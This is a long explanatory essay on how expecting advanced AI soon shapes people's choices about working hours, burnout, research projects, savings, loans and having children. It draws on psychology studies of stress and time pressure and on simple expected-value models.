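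Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, challenged her assumption that free time builds general capacities, pointing out that people spend much of it texting, watching videos and trying to impress their friends. Another reader asked how an hour spent on Egyptology or motorcycle repair could help with AI risk more than an hour spent thinking about AI risk. These are good objections to treating every free hour as an investment, but not to protecting sleep, close friendships and time to learn, which people are likely to need whatever happens. An evening of television may also help people recover, even if they learn nothing from it.

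Working too hard can also feel like self-discipline. In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. One reader described overwork as this test in reverse. Staying up late to finish something felt virtuous that evening but made the next day worse, so the disciplined choice was to stop.

### The case for sprinting

A sprint here means a period of work at a pace that uses up health, savings, friendships or skills faster than they recover. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the most direct argument for one in his reply to Salamon, though he said he was very unsure of it. He thought some people are good enough for a safety job if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. It might be best for them to try the 60-hour job, even if they may burn out and leave the field for good. That choice is more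 likely to be right if many more people will join the field later, because work done now is then worth more than work done in a few years.

The munitions data partly support him, since they suggest that 60 hours can produce much more than 35. Salamon accepted his conclusion for an imaginary world in which one engineering project decides everything within a year or two, but she thought the real world differs in several ways. A newcomer who stays well will probably be more useful in two years than she is today, which could roughly cancel the advantage of acting early. If the newcomer doesn't get the job, someone else will do it almost as well, and she can contribute elsewhere. Much of the work also requires people to notice when a project has stopped making sense, and Salamon expects people who average 35 hours to do this more than people who average 60.

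She gave no data for that last claim. Sébastien Larivée, another reader, supported it with the example of June Huh, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal although he does only a few hours of focused work a day. His case shows that great insight doesn't always require long hours, though not how most people should work. Nisan, also a reader, suggested a less risky test than taking a 60-hour job and waiting to see who burns out. People could try several jobs, notice which parts give them energy, and look for one in which they can work long hours without strain. Salamon didn't object to trying a 60-hour week for a while, as long as the person still treated their own future as important.

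Rob Bensinger, who then worked at MIRI, thought many people needed to hear nearly the opposite advice, because they could do much harder things than they realized without breaking down. He also objected to calling such work self-sacrifice, because if AI might kill you and your children, trying to prevent that is an ordinary way of looking after your family. Salamon agreed that many people underestimate their abilities, but thought these were often the same people who burn themselves out.

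Others argue for saving the sprint until it matters most. In 2021 Eli Tyre, a contributor to LessWrong, considered whether most of the useful safety work will happen in the last few months or years before the deadline, when researchers could experiment on systems much like the dangerous ones. He called this period "final crunch time" and suggested ways to prepare for it. People could learn the relevant subjects in advance, and spend a week or a month each year practising being as productive as possible, regardless of the consequences. They could also find out how much rest gives them the highest total output, which is more than the minimum they need to keep functioning. He expected people to overwork when the time came, and thought this would be a mistake.

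It is hard to tell when final crunch time has begun. One reader worried that people would waste much of it arguing about whether it had started. Someone who believes the latest forecasts may think it already has, as may someone who has thought so every year since 2021. In policy work there may be several such moments. *Policy career planning in the age of imminent* argues that a few short opportunities could account for most of a career's impact, and that nobody can reliably predict when they will come. It advises people to prepare broadly and stay ready to act fast. An adviser who is already exhausted can't act fast when a government suddenly decides to write a new law.

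Career stage matters as well. In the interview with Qureshi, recorded in May 2026, Todd considers three scenarios, from AI that outperforms people at most tasks by 2029 to a plateau that lasts for decades. He takes the short ones seriously. Forecasters he trusted had told him there was about a 10% chance that AI would begin to automate AI research that year. But he doesn't think everyone has to bet on the shortest scenario, because a new graduate and a senior government official have very different influence today.

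The official may be at the height of her influence now and could lose it at the next election, so a few months of very hard work could be worth a lot. The graduate can probably achieve more after learning a skill, and loses more if she burns out before she has used it. But Todd thinks people can move into many useful jobs in AI within months, so a graduate who has found one may have good reason to start now. She would still have reason to work at a pace she can keep up for years.

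### A simple model of a sprint

A small mathematical model, in which all the numbers are invented, can show how these considerations fit together. A person starts out well and produces an amount g each month until she burns out, which happens at a monthly rate b. While burned out, she produces nothing and recovers at a monthly rate m. If m is 1/6, recovery takes six months on average, after which she returns to her old pace and can burn out again.

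The probability that she is well after t months is m/(b+m) + [b/(b+m)] × exp(−(b+m)t). It starts at one and falls towards m/(b+m). Adding up her expected output over T months gives:

**g [ mT/(b+m) + b(1 − exp(−(b+m)T))/(b+m)² ]**

For steady work, let g = 1 and b = 0.005, so that about 6% of people burn out within a year. For a sprint, let g = 1.15 and b = 0.04, so that about 38% do. The extra 15% is close to what the munitions workers gained by going from 49 to 63 hours. Someone who already works long weeks would gain less, so the last column shows a sprint that adds only 5%. The table gives total output in months of steady, healthy work.

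| Time until the deadline | Steady work | Sprint that adds 15% | Sprint that adds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.98 | 3.28 | 2.99 |
| 12 months | 11.80 | 12.12 | 11.06 |
| 24 months | 23.47 | 23.33 | 21.30 |
| 60 months | 58.4 | 56.7 | 51.8 |

The sprint that adds 15% produces more total work than the steady pace over three months but less over five years, with the totals equal at about 21 months. Its lead starts shrinking after about seven months, when so many sprinters have burned out that their average monthly output drops below that of the steady workers. If the sprint adds only 5%, it falls behind after about 3.4 months.

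Most people don't know how long they have. Suppose the deadline is either one or five years away, and a person must choose one pace and keep to it. Sprinting gains her about 0.3 months of work if the deadline is one year away and loses her 1.7 months if it is five. She should sprint only if she thinks the chance of the one-year deadline is above about 84%. Few of the forecasts described earlier would justify that much confidence.

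She could instead sprint for a short time and then slow down, but the result depends on when she sprints. If she has five years and sprints for the first three months, she ends up about 0.15 months behind, because the people who burn out are still recovering after the sprint ends. If she sprints for the last three months, she gains about 0.3 months, because most of the harm from any burnout comes after the deadline. With a known deadline, the best plan in this model is to work steadily and then sprint for roughly the last seven months. That agrees with Tyre's idea of saving effort for the end, but in reality she wouldn't know when the last seven months had begun.

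The results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If sprinting burned out fewer than about 31% of people in the first year, instead of 38%, the sprint that adds 15% would beat steady work over any period. If recovery took two years on average instead of six months, that sprint would fall behind steady work after about nine months. Greenberg's survey gives only a very rough check on the burnout rate. If his respondents had worked in their fields for five years on average, and 59% had burned out at least once, the rate would be about 1.5% a month. That is between the model's two rates, but his respondents chose to take part, and many may have kept working through mild burnout.

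The model also leaves out people who quit the field for good and the skills that people gain with experience. Including the departures would make sprinting look worse, and including the skills would favour people who stay well. The model assumes that all work does good and that a month's work in 2031 is worth as much as a month's work in 2026, whereas Shlegeris would give more weight to the earlier month.

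### Working harder in the wrong direction

That last assumption may be false for AI safety. A forum post from June 2026, *A simple argument for trying less hard*, starts from the fact that people in the field often can't tell whether their work helps or harms. Safety research can speed up the development of stronger AI, a campaign can turn the public against its own cause, and badly written regulation can make matters worse. The post argues that people therefore need to keep checking whether they are doing harm. Because working very hard makes them more likely to find excuses for what they are doing and leaves them less time to reconsider it, the post concludes that they should try less hard, other things being equal.

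Unlike the usual warning about burnout, this argument would apply even to someone who could work 80 hours a week forever without getting tired. How much it matters depends on how uncertain the work is. The post quotes Holden Karnofsky, who for years directed one of the largest funders of AI safety, as thinking that the odds of his actions doing good are worse than 51 to 49.

Suppose a project has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. Its expected value is 0.02 units. If working harder makes either result 15% bigger, the expected value rises to 0.023. But if the extra effort also impairs people's judgement and lowers the chance of doing good to 50.8%, the expected value falls to about 0.018, which is less than if they had worked normally. For a project with a 90% chance of doing good, that chance would have to fall below about 85% before working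 harder lowered the expected value. The argument against working harder is therefore strong for speculative strategies and much weaker for work whose benefits are fairly clear, such as fixing a known security flaw.

The least certain step is the claim that effort distorts judgement. *A simple argument for trying less hard* calls this well known in psychology in a footnote, but cites no study and adds that Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the sentence. The post also suggests that wanting something and believing it are hard to tell apart. One reader replied that they are plainly different, since wanting a roast duck doesn't make anyone believe one is about to fly into their mouth. The author doesn't claim to know how much less hard people should try, and allows that arguments for trying harder may outweigh this one. The author also grants that people who expect AI soon may reasonably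 give up more of their wellbeing than others.

Another reader pointed out that questioning your own plans also takes effort, so the real danger is rushing in a direction chosen in advance. The author doubted that consciously trying to be objective would be enough to remove the bias. But other people can help correct it. Someone who works 50 hours a week could spend five of them asking critics whether her project should exist.

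## How does time pressure change judgement?

Asking critics whether a project should exist helps only if the person asking can still take the alternatives seriously. In the 1970s the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann argued that people do this badly when they think time is short. Their theory covers decisions in which every option seems risky. In such decisions, people who hope to find a better option search carefully and compare what they find, provided they believe they have time. If they think they don't, they search frantically and seize whatever promises immediate relief. Janis and Mann called this way of making decisions hypervigilance, or panic. Clinicians use "hypervigilance" more broadly, to mean constant watchfulness.

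People can also cope badly by ignoring the risk and carrying on as before, or by adopting whichever course others recommend most. People who have given up hope of finding a good option tend to avoid the decision, and R2 Resilience's *Decision Making* (2022) gives procrastination and passing the buck as examples. The theory therefore predicts that a researcher who thinks no project will help will put off choosing one, while a researcher who thinks she has only a year will choose too soon.

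In this theory, whether people panic depends on how much time they believe they have. Two people could each have a month to make the same choice, and only the one who thinks a month is too short would panic.

### Stress and first impressions

Giora Keinan tested part of the theory in *Decision Making Under Stress* (1987). He asked 101 undergraduates to solve multiple-choice problems on a computer that recorded how they looked through the answers. Those who were expecting electric shocks more often answered before they had seen every option, and they moved between options less systematically. How people searched was related to whether they answered correctly. It made no difference whether they thought they could control the shocks.

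Keinan set no time limit, so fear alone was enough to make people hurry. A frightened researcher with a free afternoon might also stop looking too early. But a quick, partial search isn't always a mistake. *Vigilant and Hypervigilant Decision Making* (1997), by Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas, reports that people who searched hastily did better than people who tried to be thorough on a task modelled on real working conditions. Being thorough takes too long when information arrives faster than anyone can study it, but that is rarely the case when choosing a research project.

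Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, tested whether time pressure makes people stick to their first idea and overlook other possibilities. In three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 women training as teachers, they varied the time limit for forming an opinion of a stranger, marking a pupil's essay or estimating a number. Participants with little time gave more weight to what they had heard first about the stranger, let the pupil's ethnic background affect the mark more, and stayed closer to the number they had started from.

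Fear of being wrong had the opposite effect. People who expected someone to evaluate their judgement were more open to other possibilities. Kruglanski and Freund predicted that a deadline would affect these people most, presumably because they would otherwise have thought for longest. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* describes three more experiments, which used some different ways of making people want a quick answer or fear a wrong one and confirmed the main predictions.

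Psychologists explain such results by a need for closure, a desire for a definite answer. According to *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), people with this need "seize" on an answer as soon as they can and then "freeze" on it. In AI safety, a person could seize on a predicted date as easily as on a plan, and then discount forecasts of other dates.

But first impressions may matter less than these experiments suggest. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality* lists three attempts to replicate Solomon Asch's classic study of how people form impressions. None clearly succeeded, although one found a small effect of hearing something first. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) found that when people judged others' actual behaviour in several situations, their overall impressions depended more on the later situations than on the early ones. None of this work tested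 deadlines, but if first impressions have little influence in realistic settings, a deadline that strengthens them in a laboratory may change little elsewhere.

### Hurrying past a stranger

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied how hurry affects people who have devoted their lives to doing good. Their 40 participants were students at Princeton Theological Seminary, who had to walk to the building next door to record a short talk. Some were to talk about careers for seminary students, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a man whom robbers have left half dead. An assistant told each student that he was late, that the people next door were ready for him, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

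Five of the eight students with time to spare offered some kind of help, compared with ten of the 22 whom the assistant had sent straight over and one of the ten who were late. The groups were small, and a mistake in the random assignment made them uneven. Even so, if hurry had no effect, a gap as large as the one between the first and last groups would occur only about 4% of the time.

The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference to whether students helped, but the study was too small to rule out a fairly large effect. Ten of the 19 students who were thinking about the Good Samaritan helped, compared with six of the other 21.

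The late students may still have cared about the man in the doorway. Darley and Batson suggested that some were torn between him and the assistant who was waiting for them. Batson and five colleagues tested this in *Failure to Help When in a Hurry* (1978) with 40 students, some of whom believed their appointment was important and others that it was unimportant. Those who were late for something important seldom stopped, while those with time to spare and little at stake usually did. Someone who thinks her work could prevent a catastrophe within two years is in much the same position as the students who were late for something important.

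She may be right to pass some things by. But the seminarians were hurrying to record a three-to-five-minute talk, and stopping for one minute would have done little harm. If urgency makes people treat every delay as equally serious, they will neglect a sick friend or a colleague's warning even when they could easily spare the time.

### Creative work under deadlines

Teresa Amabile, Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer studied time pressure at work for *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002), analysing more than 9,000 diary entries by 177 people in 22 project teams at seven American companies. Every working day, participants rated how much time pressure they felt and described something that had happened at work. The researchers then searched the descriptions for signs of creative thinking, such as a new idea or a discovery.

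People were 45% less likely to think creatively on days of very high time pressure than on days of low pressure. They also had fewer ideas over the next two days. Yet they tended to feel more creative when the pressure was high. A researcher who says she does her best thinking just before a deadline may therefore be mistaken, much as people in the sleep experiments misjudged how well they were coping.

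Some people did think creatively under great pressure. Amabile and her colleagues described them as being on a mission. They believed the work was important, understood why it was urgent, and could concentrate on one problem for much of the day. The researchers compared them to the NASA engineers who, during the Apollo 13 accident in 1970, worked out how the astronauts could build an air filter from materials on board. But most people under high pressure were on what the researchers called a treadmill. Their days were full of meetings, interruptions and last-minute changes, and they often couldn't see why the work was so urgent.

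People in AI safety usually understand why their work is urgent, but believing in the mission isn't enough to produce creative thinking. In the diaries, creative thinking also went with uninterrupted time, which an adviser who spends the day answering messages about the latest model doesn't have.

The study can't prove that pressure stopped people from having ideas, because a project in trouble could cause both the pressure and the lack of ideas. It also doesn't show how good the ideas were. Experiments give some support to its main finding. Kris Byron, Shalini Khazanchi and Deborah Nazarian (2010) combined 76 of them in *The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity*. Expecting a mildly stressful evaluation made people more creative, while expecting a highly stressful one made them less so. Stress that people couldn't control also reduced creativity, which may matter in work on AI risk,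 where most people have no say in how quickly AI companies move.

### How large and reliable the effects are

On average, stress makes decisions only slightly worse. Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand combined 32 data sets with 1,829 participants in *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2016). People who had just been through something stressful took more risks, sought rewards more and made worse choices than others, with an average difference of 0.17 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen stressed person would do worse than a randomly chosen unstressed person about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was larger in tasks where risk-taking was penalised and almost absent in other tasks.

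In another meta-analysis, Grant Shields, Matthew Sazma and Andrew Yonelinas (2016) found that acute stress impairs working memory and makes it harder to switch from one way of thinking to another. Yu (2016), in *Stress potentiates decision biases*, suggests that stressed people rely more on intuition and less on deliberation. This could hinder a researcher who needs to abandon a plan, though an experienced engineer who recognises a fault may do just as well by trusting her intuition.

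Averages also hide differences in how people respond. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a challenge, which people think they can meet, from a threat, which seems too much for them. The researchers used encouraging or discouraging feedback to make people feel challenged or threatened, and those who felt challenged corrected their first rough estimates more. Managers in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (2017) used six strategies to deal with time pressure. They could see it as a hindrance that made a decision worse or as a challenge that improved it.

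Stress may even help when people must react to danger at once, though very little work on AI risk requires a decision within a second. In *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?*, researchers put police officers in a stressful situation and then had them decide quickly whether to shoot armed and unarmed men in a computer simulation. Officers with larger rises in cortisol, a stress hormone, made fewer mistakes.

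Some well-known findings about time pressure have failed to replicate. Bouwmeester et al. (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated an experiment in which people who had to decide quickly gave more money to a shared project. Across 21 laboratories, the deadline made almost no difference when the researchers counted everyone. The effect reappeared only when they left out the roughly two thirds of the hurried group who had missed the time limit. People who manage to answer quickly may be more generous or more confident, so leaving out the rest can create an effect that the deadline didn't cause.

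Research on scarcity has a mixed record too. Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir proposed in *Some Consequences of Having Too Little* (2012) that people who are short of money, time or anything else concentrate on the shortage and neglect other things. In one of their experiments, players of a quiz game could borrow time from later rounds at a high rate of interest. Those with little time borrowed too much and scored worse than when borrowing was impossible. This resembles the borrowing from the future that Salamon warns against.

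In another of their experiments, people given few guesses in a word game did worse on a later test of attention. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) could not reproduce this result. The original team also failed to reproduce it when they repeated their experiments for *An Exercise in Self-Replication* (2019), but they did find the excessive borrowing again. Michael O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 other scarcity studies, and some results replicated strongly while others clearly did not. There is therefore better evidence that people short of time borrow too much than that scarcity makes people think less well in general.

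### From minutes to years

Most of these experiments put people under pressure for a few minutes. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years lives with the deadline for much longer, but she can wait a day before making almost any decision. Comparing projects for a week would take about 1% of her remaining time, which would be worthwhile if it improved her choice by slightly more than 1%. The forecast leaves her time to do this, so if she chooses in an afternoon, fear may have made her hurry, as it did Keinan's students.

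A few studies cover longer periods. Webster, Richter and Kruglanski (1996), in *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*, found that students who had just sat a long final exam relied more on first impressions than fresh students did. The difference disappeared when the tired students expected to have to justify their judgements. The exam pressure lasted hours, and the effects in Amabile's diaries lasted days.

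*The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making* (Harrison and Horne, 2000) reviews research relevant to managers and military commanders who work through long crises. After short-term sleep loss, people could still solve complex logical problems, apparently because they found the problems interesting enough to make an effort. They were worse at dealing with the unexpected, thinking of new ideas and revising plans. A tired AI researcher could therefore keep writing good code but fail to notice that the experiment no longer makes sense.

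*Psychosocial Stress Reversibly Disrupts Prefrontal Processing and Attentional Control* (Conor Liston, Bruce McEwen and B. J. Casey, 2009) is the longest comparison. It compared 20 medical students who had spent a month preparing for a major exam with 20 people under less stress. The students found it harder to shift their attention from one feature of a task to another, but they had recovered after a month of lower stress. They knew when the exam would end, whereas people who worry about AI may not get a similar month to recover.

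The evidence only covers pressure lasting up to a month or so. People under pressure for years may adapt, or the damage may build up. The studies also link poor decisions to fear, tiredness and lost sleep, not to believing in a deadline. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 but sleeps well and isn't frightened may decide as well as anyone else.

Working in a group won't necessarily correct an anxious person's mistakes. *Anxiety and defective decision making* argues that anxious groups tend to agree too early unless something prevents it. The paper is theoretical and has no new data, but the close-knit circles where many people discuss AI timelines would be a good place to test the idea.

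### Fear and the choice of a career

In *Desperation Hamster Wheels* (2020), Nicole Ross describes how fear limited the careers she considered. In her first few jobs she desperately wanted to do good and worried that she wouldn't. One Saturday she was reading a book on biosafety, a field she was thinking of entering. She found the book interesting but was so worn out that she had to force herself through each page, telling herself, "If I don't do this excellently, I'll be a failure."

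She looked for ways to do good only through the organisation she already worked for, and considered only the roles her community praised most. She kept trying to do research because she thought it was especially valuable, though she hadn't yet learned to do it well. Every mistake felt like proof that she would never be useful, which made it harder to learn. Poor results made her more desperate, which made her results worse. She later approached her career with more curiosity and found a role that suited her unusually well.

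Ross's story fits Janis and Mann's description of people who adopt the course that others recommend most. It also looks like seizing and freezing, since she kept doing research long after she had evidence that it was going badly. But she doesn't mention a deadline. She says her self-worth depended on her impact and she saw herself as either good enough or not, so this is a case of fear without urgency. She was also taking medication for anxiety and depression by the time things improved, and isn't sure what helped. A deadline could have made her position worse by leaving no time to learn research properly or look for another role.

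Stress about having an impact put another reader off thinking about new and useful research projects at all, which is closer to avoidance than to panic. Ross replied that she finds it stressful and distracting to assess her own impact more than a couple of times a year, yet she ranks her tasks by expected value every day and finds it useful. For her, at least, deciding what matters most isn't harmful as long as she doesn't judge her worth by the answer.

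### The appeal of forced moves

People can also be attracted to urgency. In a review of Anna Salamon's post on emergencies, one reader admitted to being drawn to situations in which every move is forced, such as having to put out a fire. In the reader's description, the trade-offs are easy, you have to make any harder decisions quickly, and you don't really have to take responsibility for the rest. The reader had begun to notice this attraction even when following it was unhealthy.

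A short deadline can settle many hard questions at once. Someone who is unsure whether to start a PhD, move to another city or end a relationship may be relieved to conclude that AI leaves no time for any of it. Valentine traces the appeal of the apocalypse to hidden pain, but the reader's explanation assumes only that people dislike difficult choices. It would also help explain why some people keep a deadline in mind after forecasts have changed.

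Believing that a situation is urgent can be comforting because it simplifies decisions. The belief may still be true, since real emergencies simplify decisions too, but the comfort is a reason to check whether there are other options. A person who says she has no choice but to take a particular job could try to name two other useful things she might do this year. If she can, she does have a choice and should compare the job with them.

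The reader also pointed out that campaigners have a reason to call something an emergency whether or not it is one, because doing so attracts attention and labour. The reader concluded that real emergencies are much rarer than people claim. That is a sensible response to alarm alone, but a measurement of how fast AI systems are improving has to be addressed separately.

Salamon thinks an emergency can also broaden a person's choices. Like a close encounter with death, it may make people notice habits and obligations they never chose. They might then find the courage to try research that could produce new insights, instead of research that feels predictable. She suggests checking whether someone's behaviour is unusually good or unusually bad for their abilities in the long run. A researcher who says she has no time to read a textbook is probably not responding to the emergency in this way.

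### Do short timelines distort research?

If people across the field expect advanced AI soon, they may also favour predictable projects that resemble their last one and are certain to produce a paper, and neglect new ideas that could take years. Funding programmes can add to this, since a fellow with 12 weeks has good reason to pick something she already knows how to do.

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), independent researcher John Wentworth argued that most researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on instead of the ones that matter most, like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He mostly blamed incentives and the difficulty of the central problems, which would have the same effect even if AI were decades away. Counting such projects therefore couldn't show that short timelines were the cause.

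The main reply is that quick projects are the right choice if the forecasts of short timelines are correct. A method that needs ten years of work is useless for controlling a system that arrives in two. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in *What's the Short Timeline Plan?* (2025) that a plan for AI arriving within a few years shouldn't depend on major scientific breakthroughs. He favoured measures such as monitoring models closely and keeping their written reasoning readable, which people can start on now.

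How far this reply goes depends on how long it takes to test a new idea. Suppose a familiar project produces one unit of progress a month. Testing a new direction takes *k* months and has a probability *p* of success, after which it produces *v* units a month. If it fails, the researcher returns to the familiar project. With *T* months left, the test is worth doing when:

**p(v − 1)(T − k) > k**

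The table shows the total progress expected before the deadline. It uses invented numbers, in which a test takes three months and a success produces five units a month.

| Months left | Familiar project | New idea with a 10% chance | New idea with a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 12 | 12.6 | 9.7 |
| 24 | 24 | 29.4 | 22.7 |
| 60 | 60 | 79.8 | 61.6 |

An idea with a 10% chance of working is worth testing if more than 10.5 months remain, and one with a 2% chance if more than 40.5 months remain. Someone who expects to have two years left is therefore right to drop the 2% idea, but wrong to drop every unfamiliar idea. A short deadline favours quick tests over slow ones, and a new idea can be quick to test.

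These chances are hard to estimate. In the discussion of Ross's post, one reader cited the philosopher Amanda Askell's argument that, when two options look about equally good, people should generally favour the one with less evidence behind it, because they can learn more from it. Another replied that early estimates are often too optimistic, especially for options that look unusually good on little evidence. In the example above, if the true chance is 5% instead of 10%, the test needs more than 18 months to be worthwhile. What people learn also becomes less valuable as the deadline approaches, because they have less time to use it.

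In this model, each extra month adds the same amount to the value of testing an idea, so whether a test is worthwhile depends on the average time left. Planning only for the earliest date would be a common mistake. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in one year or in ten has 66 months on average. She should test even the idea with a 2% chance, although the test will be a waste if the earlier date is right. In this model, as in the model of a sprint, a month of work has the same value whenever it happens, whereas Shlegeris would give the earlier date more weight.

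AI could also shorten the research itself, perhaps cutting a six-year project to one year if AI systems come to do most of the work. Having worked out the right questions in advance would then be useful. The speed-up helps only if people can trust the systems' results and it comes early enough to leave time to use them.

Researchers could look for distorted judgement by asking people which projects they rejected and what they would do if the deadline were five years later. Someone who set priorities carefully should be able to answer both questions, but someone who seized the first option probably never considered another. Researchers could also compare grant applications from before and after the forecasts changed in November. If applicants were responding only to the new timelines, they should have dropped slow projects but kept unfamiliar ones that are quick to test.

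A choice that is right for one researcher can be a mistake if everyone makes it. One person usually has to commit to one or two projects, but a field of more than a thousand people can prepare for several possible AI arrival dates at once. If 900 of them are already working on methods for AI arriving in 2027, another person may do more good by working on something that will be useful only if it arrives in 2035.

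## When does desperation lead to reckless or irreversible decisions?

A person who thinks time is short may make a desperate decision because every ordinary option seems too slow or certain to fail. Such a decision can be much harder to undo than a poor choice of research project. It may affect only her own savings and family, or it may be a plan to stop every AI company in the world.

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), the blogger thezvi asks people tempted to borrow heavily what they will do if the world hasn't ended by 2033. The same question is useful for most personal choices, because it makes people consider whether they could live with the result if they were wrong about the date.

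### Degrees, pensions and loans

Alice Blair, who started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, told Forbes two years later that she had feared AI might kill her before she could graduate. She left and became a technical writer for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Her decision was less drastic than it sounds because she had work to go to and many universities let students come back. A student who leaves with no job and no right to return takes a much bigger risk based on the same forecast.

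Leaving can also be good for someone's health. Tobes (2024), in *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, recalls meeting a PhD student in London in 2021 who was frightened of AI and lonely, because nobody in his lab took the danger seriously. A year later he had quit and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him. Since his forecast hadn't changed, leaving the lab may be what helped him.

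The title of the post comes from a party in 2022, where an AI safety researcher said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. Tobes then spent weeks wondering whether to pay in less too. Daniel Ellsberg, who died in 2023 aged 92, made a similar choice while working on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation during the Cold War. He wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he had not joined RAND's generous retirement plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

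A forecast can justify saving less for old age, but only an extreme one can justify saving nothing. Suppose a person divides a fixed sum between the next few decades and an equally long old age. In a simple economic model with no interest, where doubling her spending always adds the same amount to her wellbeing, she should save *p*/(1 + *p*) of the money if her chance of an ordinary old age is *p*. That is half if she is certain to have one, a third if her chance is 50%, and a sixth if it is 20%. She should still save at low odds because an old age with no money at all would be so bad.

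Similarly, thezvi advises people to save most of what they would otherwise have saved. He adds that Americans can empty a retirement account early for a 10% penalty plus tax, so the money remains available in an emergency, including one caused by AI. British savers generally can't touch a pension before 55, or 57 from 2028, so they have more reason to keep some of their savings outside one.

After two AI announcements in one week of February 2024, one reader of the pension post regretted every contribution they had made. Their median forecast had moved only a little, but they now thought very late dates were less likely. Late dates are the right ones to consider when deciding about a pension, since a 30-year-old needs the money only if the world is still fairly normal in 2060. But two announcements are weak evidence about what will happen by then.

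Borrowing is riskier than not saving. A loan of $50,000 at 10% interest grows to about $97,000 in seven years, and a borrower who plans to repay it has to start preparing almost immediately. Apart from mortgages, thezvi thinks large debts make sense only for someone who is very confident of the date and has an excellent use for the money. Otherwise the debt may come due shortly before the borrower could have done the most good with the money.

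Critics sometimes say that people who really expected the end of the world would borrow as much as they could. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, have often had to answer this. In *What does it do to your daily life*, they point out that no bank would lend to someone who honestly explained the plan, and they refuse to lie about it. They also don't pay into retirement accounts, but they say this reveals little because they could already afford to retire. A junior researcher who copied them would be taking a risk that they aren't. thezvi also warns against burning bridges just to satisfy people who ask why you haven't.

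Some believers act with complete confidence. The preacher Harold Camping predicted that the end of the world would begin on 21 May 2011, and shortly beforehand economists offered some of his followers either $5 immediately or a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. Nearly all took the $5, according to *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick and colleagues, 2016). Someone 90% sure of the date should have waited for the $500, because even a 10% chance of receiving it was worth $50 in expectation. Another believer, a retired transit worker in New York, had spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements for the date.

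People who fear AI can pick up one another's confidence, even though they usually speak of probabilities. thezvi recalls an earlier group who became sure that AI was about to change everything and made poor decisions as a result. He thinks they mostly copied each other. He adds that a mistake is harder to admit when admitting it would have serious consequences. Someone who spent her pension because she expected AI to change everything soon therefore has a reason to keep believing it will.

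Cheap precautions don't have this problem. Early in 2020, one of Tobes's housemates filled his cupboard with soup because people on the internet expected a pandemic, and the others rolled their eyes. He was right, but if he had been wrong, he would only have been left with more soup than he needed.

### Postponing children

Delaying having a child becomes harder to reverse with age. *Realizing a Desired Family Size* (Habbema and colleagues, 2015) used a computer model of fertility to estimate when couples should start trying. For a 90% chance of having one child without IVF, they should start by the time the woman is 32, or 27 if they want two children. A three-year delay is therefore much riskier for a woman of 37 than for a woman of 24, even if they have the same AI timelines.

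Anna Salamon, who put off having a child because she expected AI soon, came to see the delay as damaging. thezvi advises nearly everyone to have the children they want. He would consider an exception only in a very few cases, where someone is uniquely placed to reduce the risk, and he tells the reader that "yours is not one of them". He argues that people can do only so much creative work in a day, so having children reduces that work less than expected, though this may not hold for parents of newborns.

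He also says that he would rather exist for a short time than never exist. This is a moral judgement, and someone can reject it without being wrong about the forecast if she thinks it wrong to bring a child into such danger. Her reason is then the child's welfare. But if she is postponing having a child only to gain working hours, she should ask how much she will achieve in those hours and whether she would accept the trade if AI took another 15 years.

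### When a gamble seems better than losing

Desperate people often take risks that they would normally refuse. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to make choices about imaginary money. When the choice was between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, most people (80%) took the certain gain. But when it was between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% gambled, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the study's questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and found much the same pattern, though many of the effects were weaker.

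In experiments with imaginary money, people often gamble to avoid a certain loss. We might expect someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain to find gambles attractive for a similar reason, even when they make things worse. But choices about imaginary money are very different from choices about human extinction, and when the odds are very poor, a gamble may be the best choice.

Suppose a plan adds one percentage point to the chance of avoiding catastrophe but removes a tenth of the existing chance, perhaps by discrediting people working on slower solutions. If the existing chance is *p*, the plan changes it by 0.01 − 0.1*p*. The last column of the table shows the change if the plan removes three tenths of the existing chance instead.

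| Existing chance of success | Change if the plan destroys a tenth of it | Change if the plan destroys three tenths of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.8 points | +0.4 points |
| 5% | +0.5 points | −0.5 points |
| 10% | 0 | −2 points |
| 25% | −1.5 points | −6.5 points |
| 50% | −4 points | −14 points |

Two people who agree about everything else can therefore both reason correctly and still disagree about the plan, because one thinks the existing chance of a good outcome is 5% and the other thinks it is 50%. But the pessimist also needs a good estimate of the damage. If she expects the plan to raise the 5% chance by half a percentage point, and it does three times as much harm as she expected, it lowers the chance by half a point instead.

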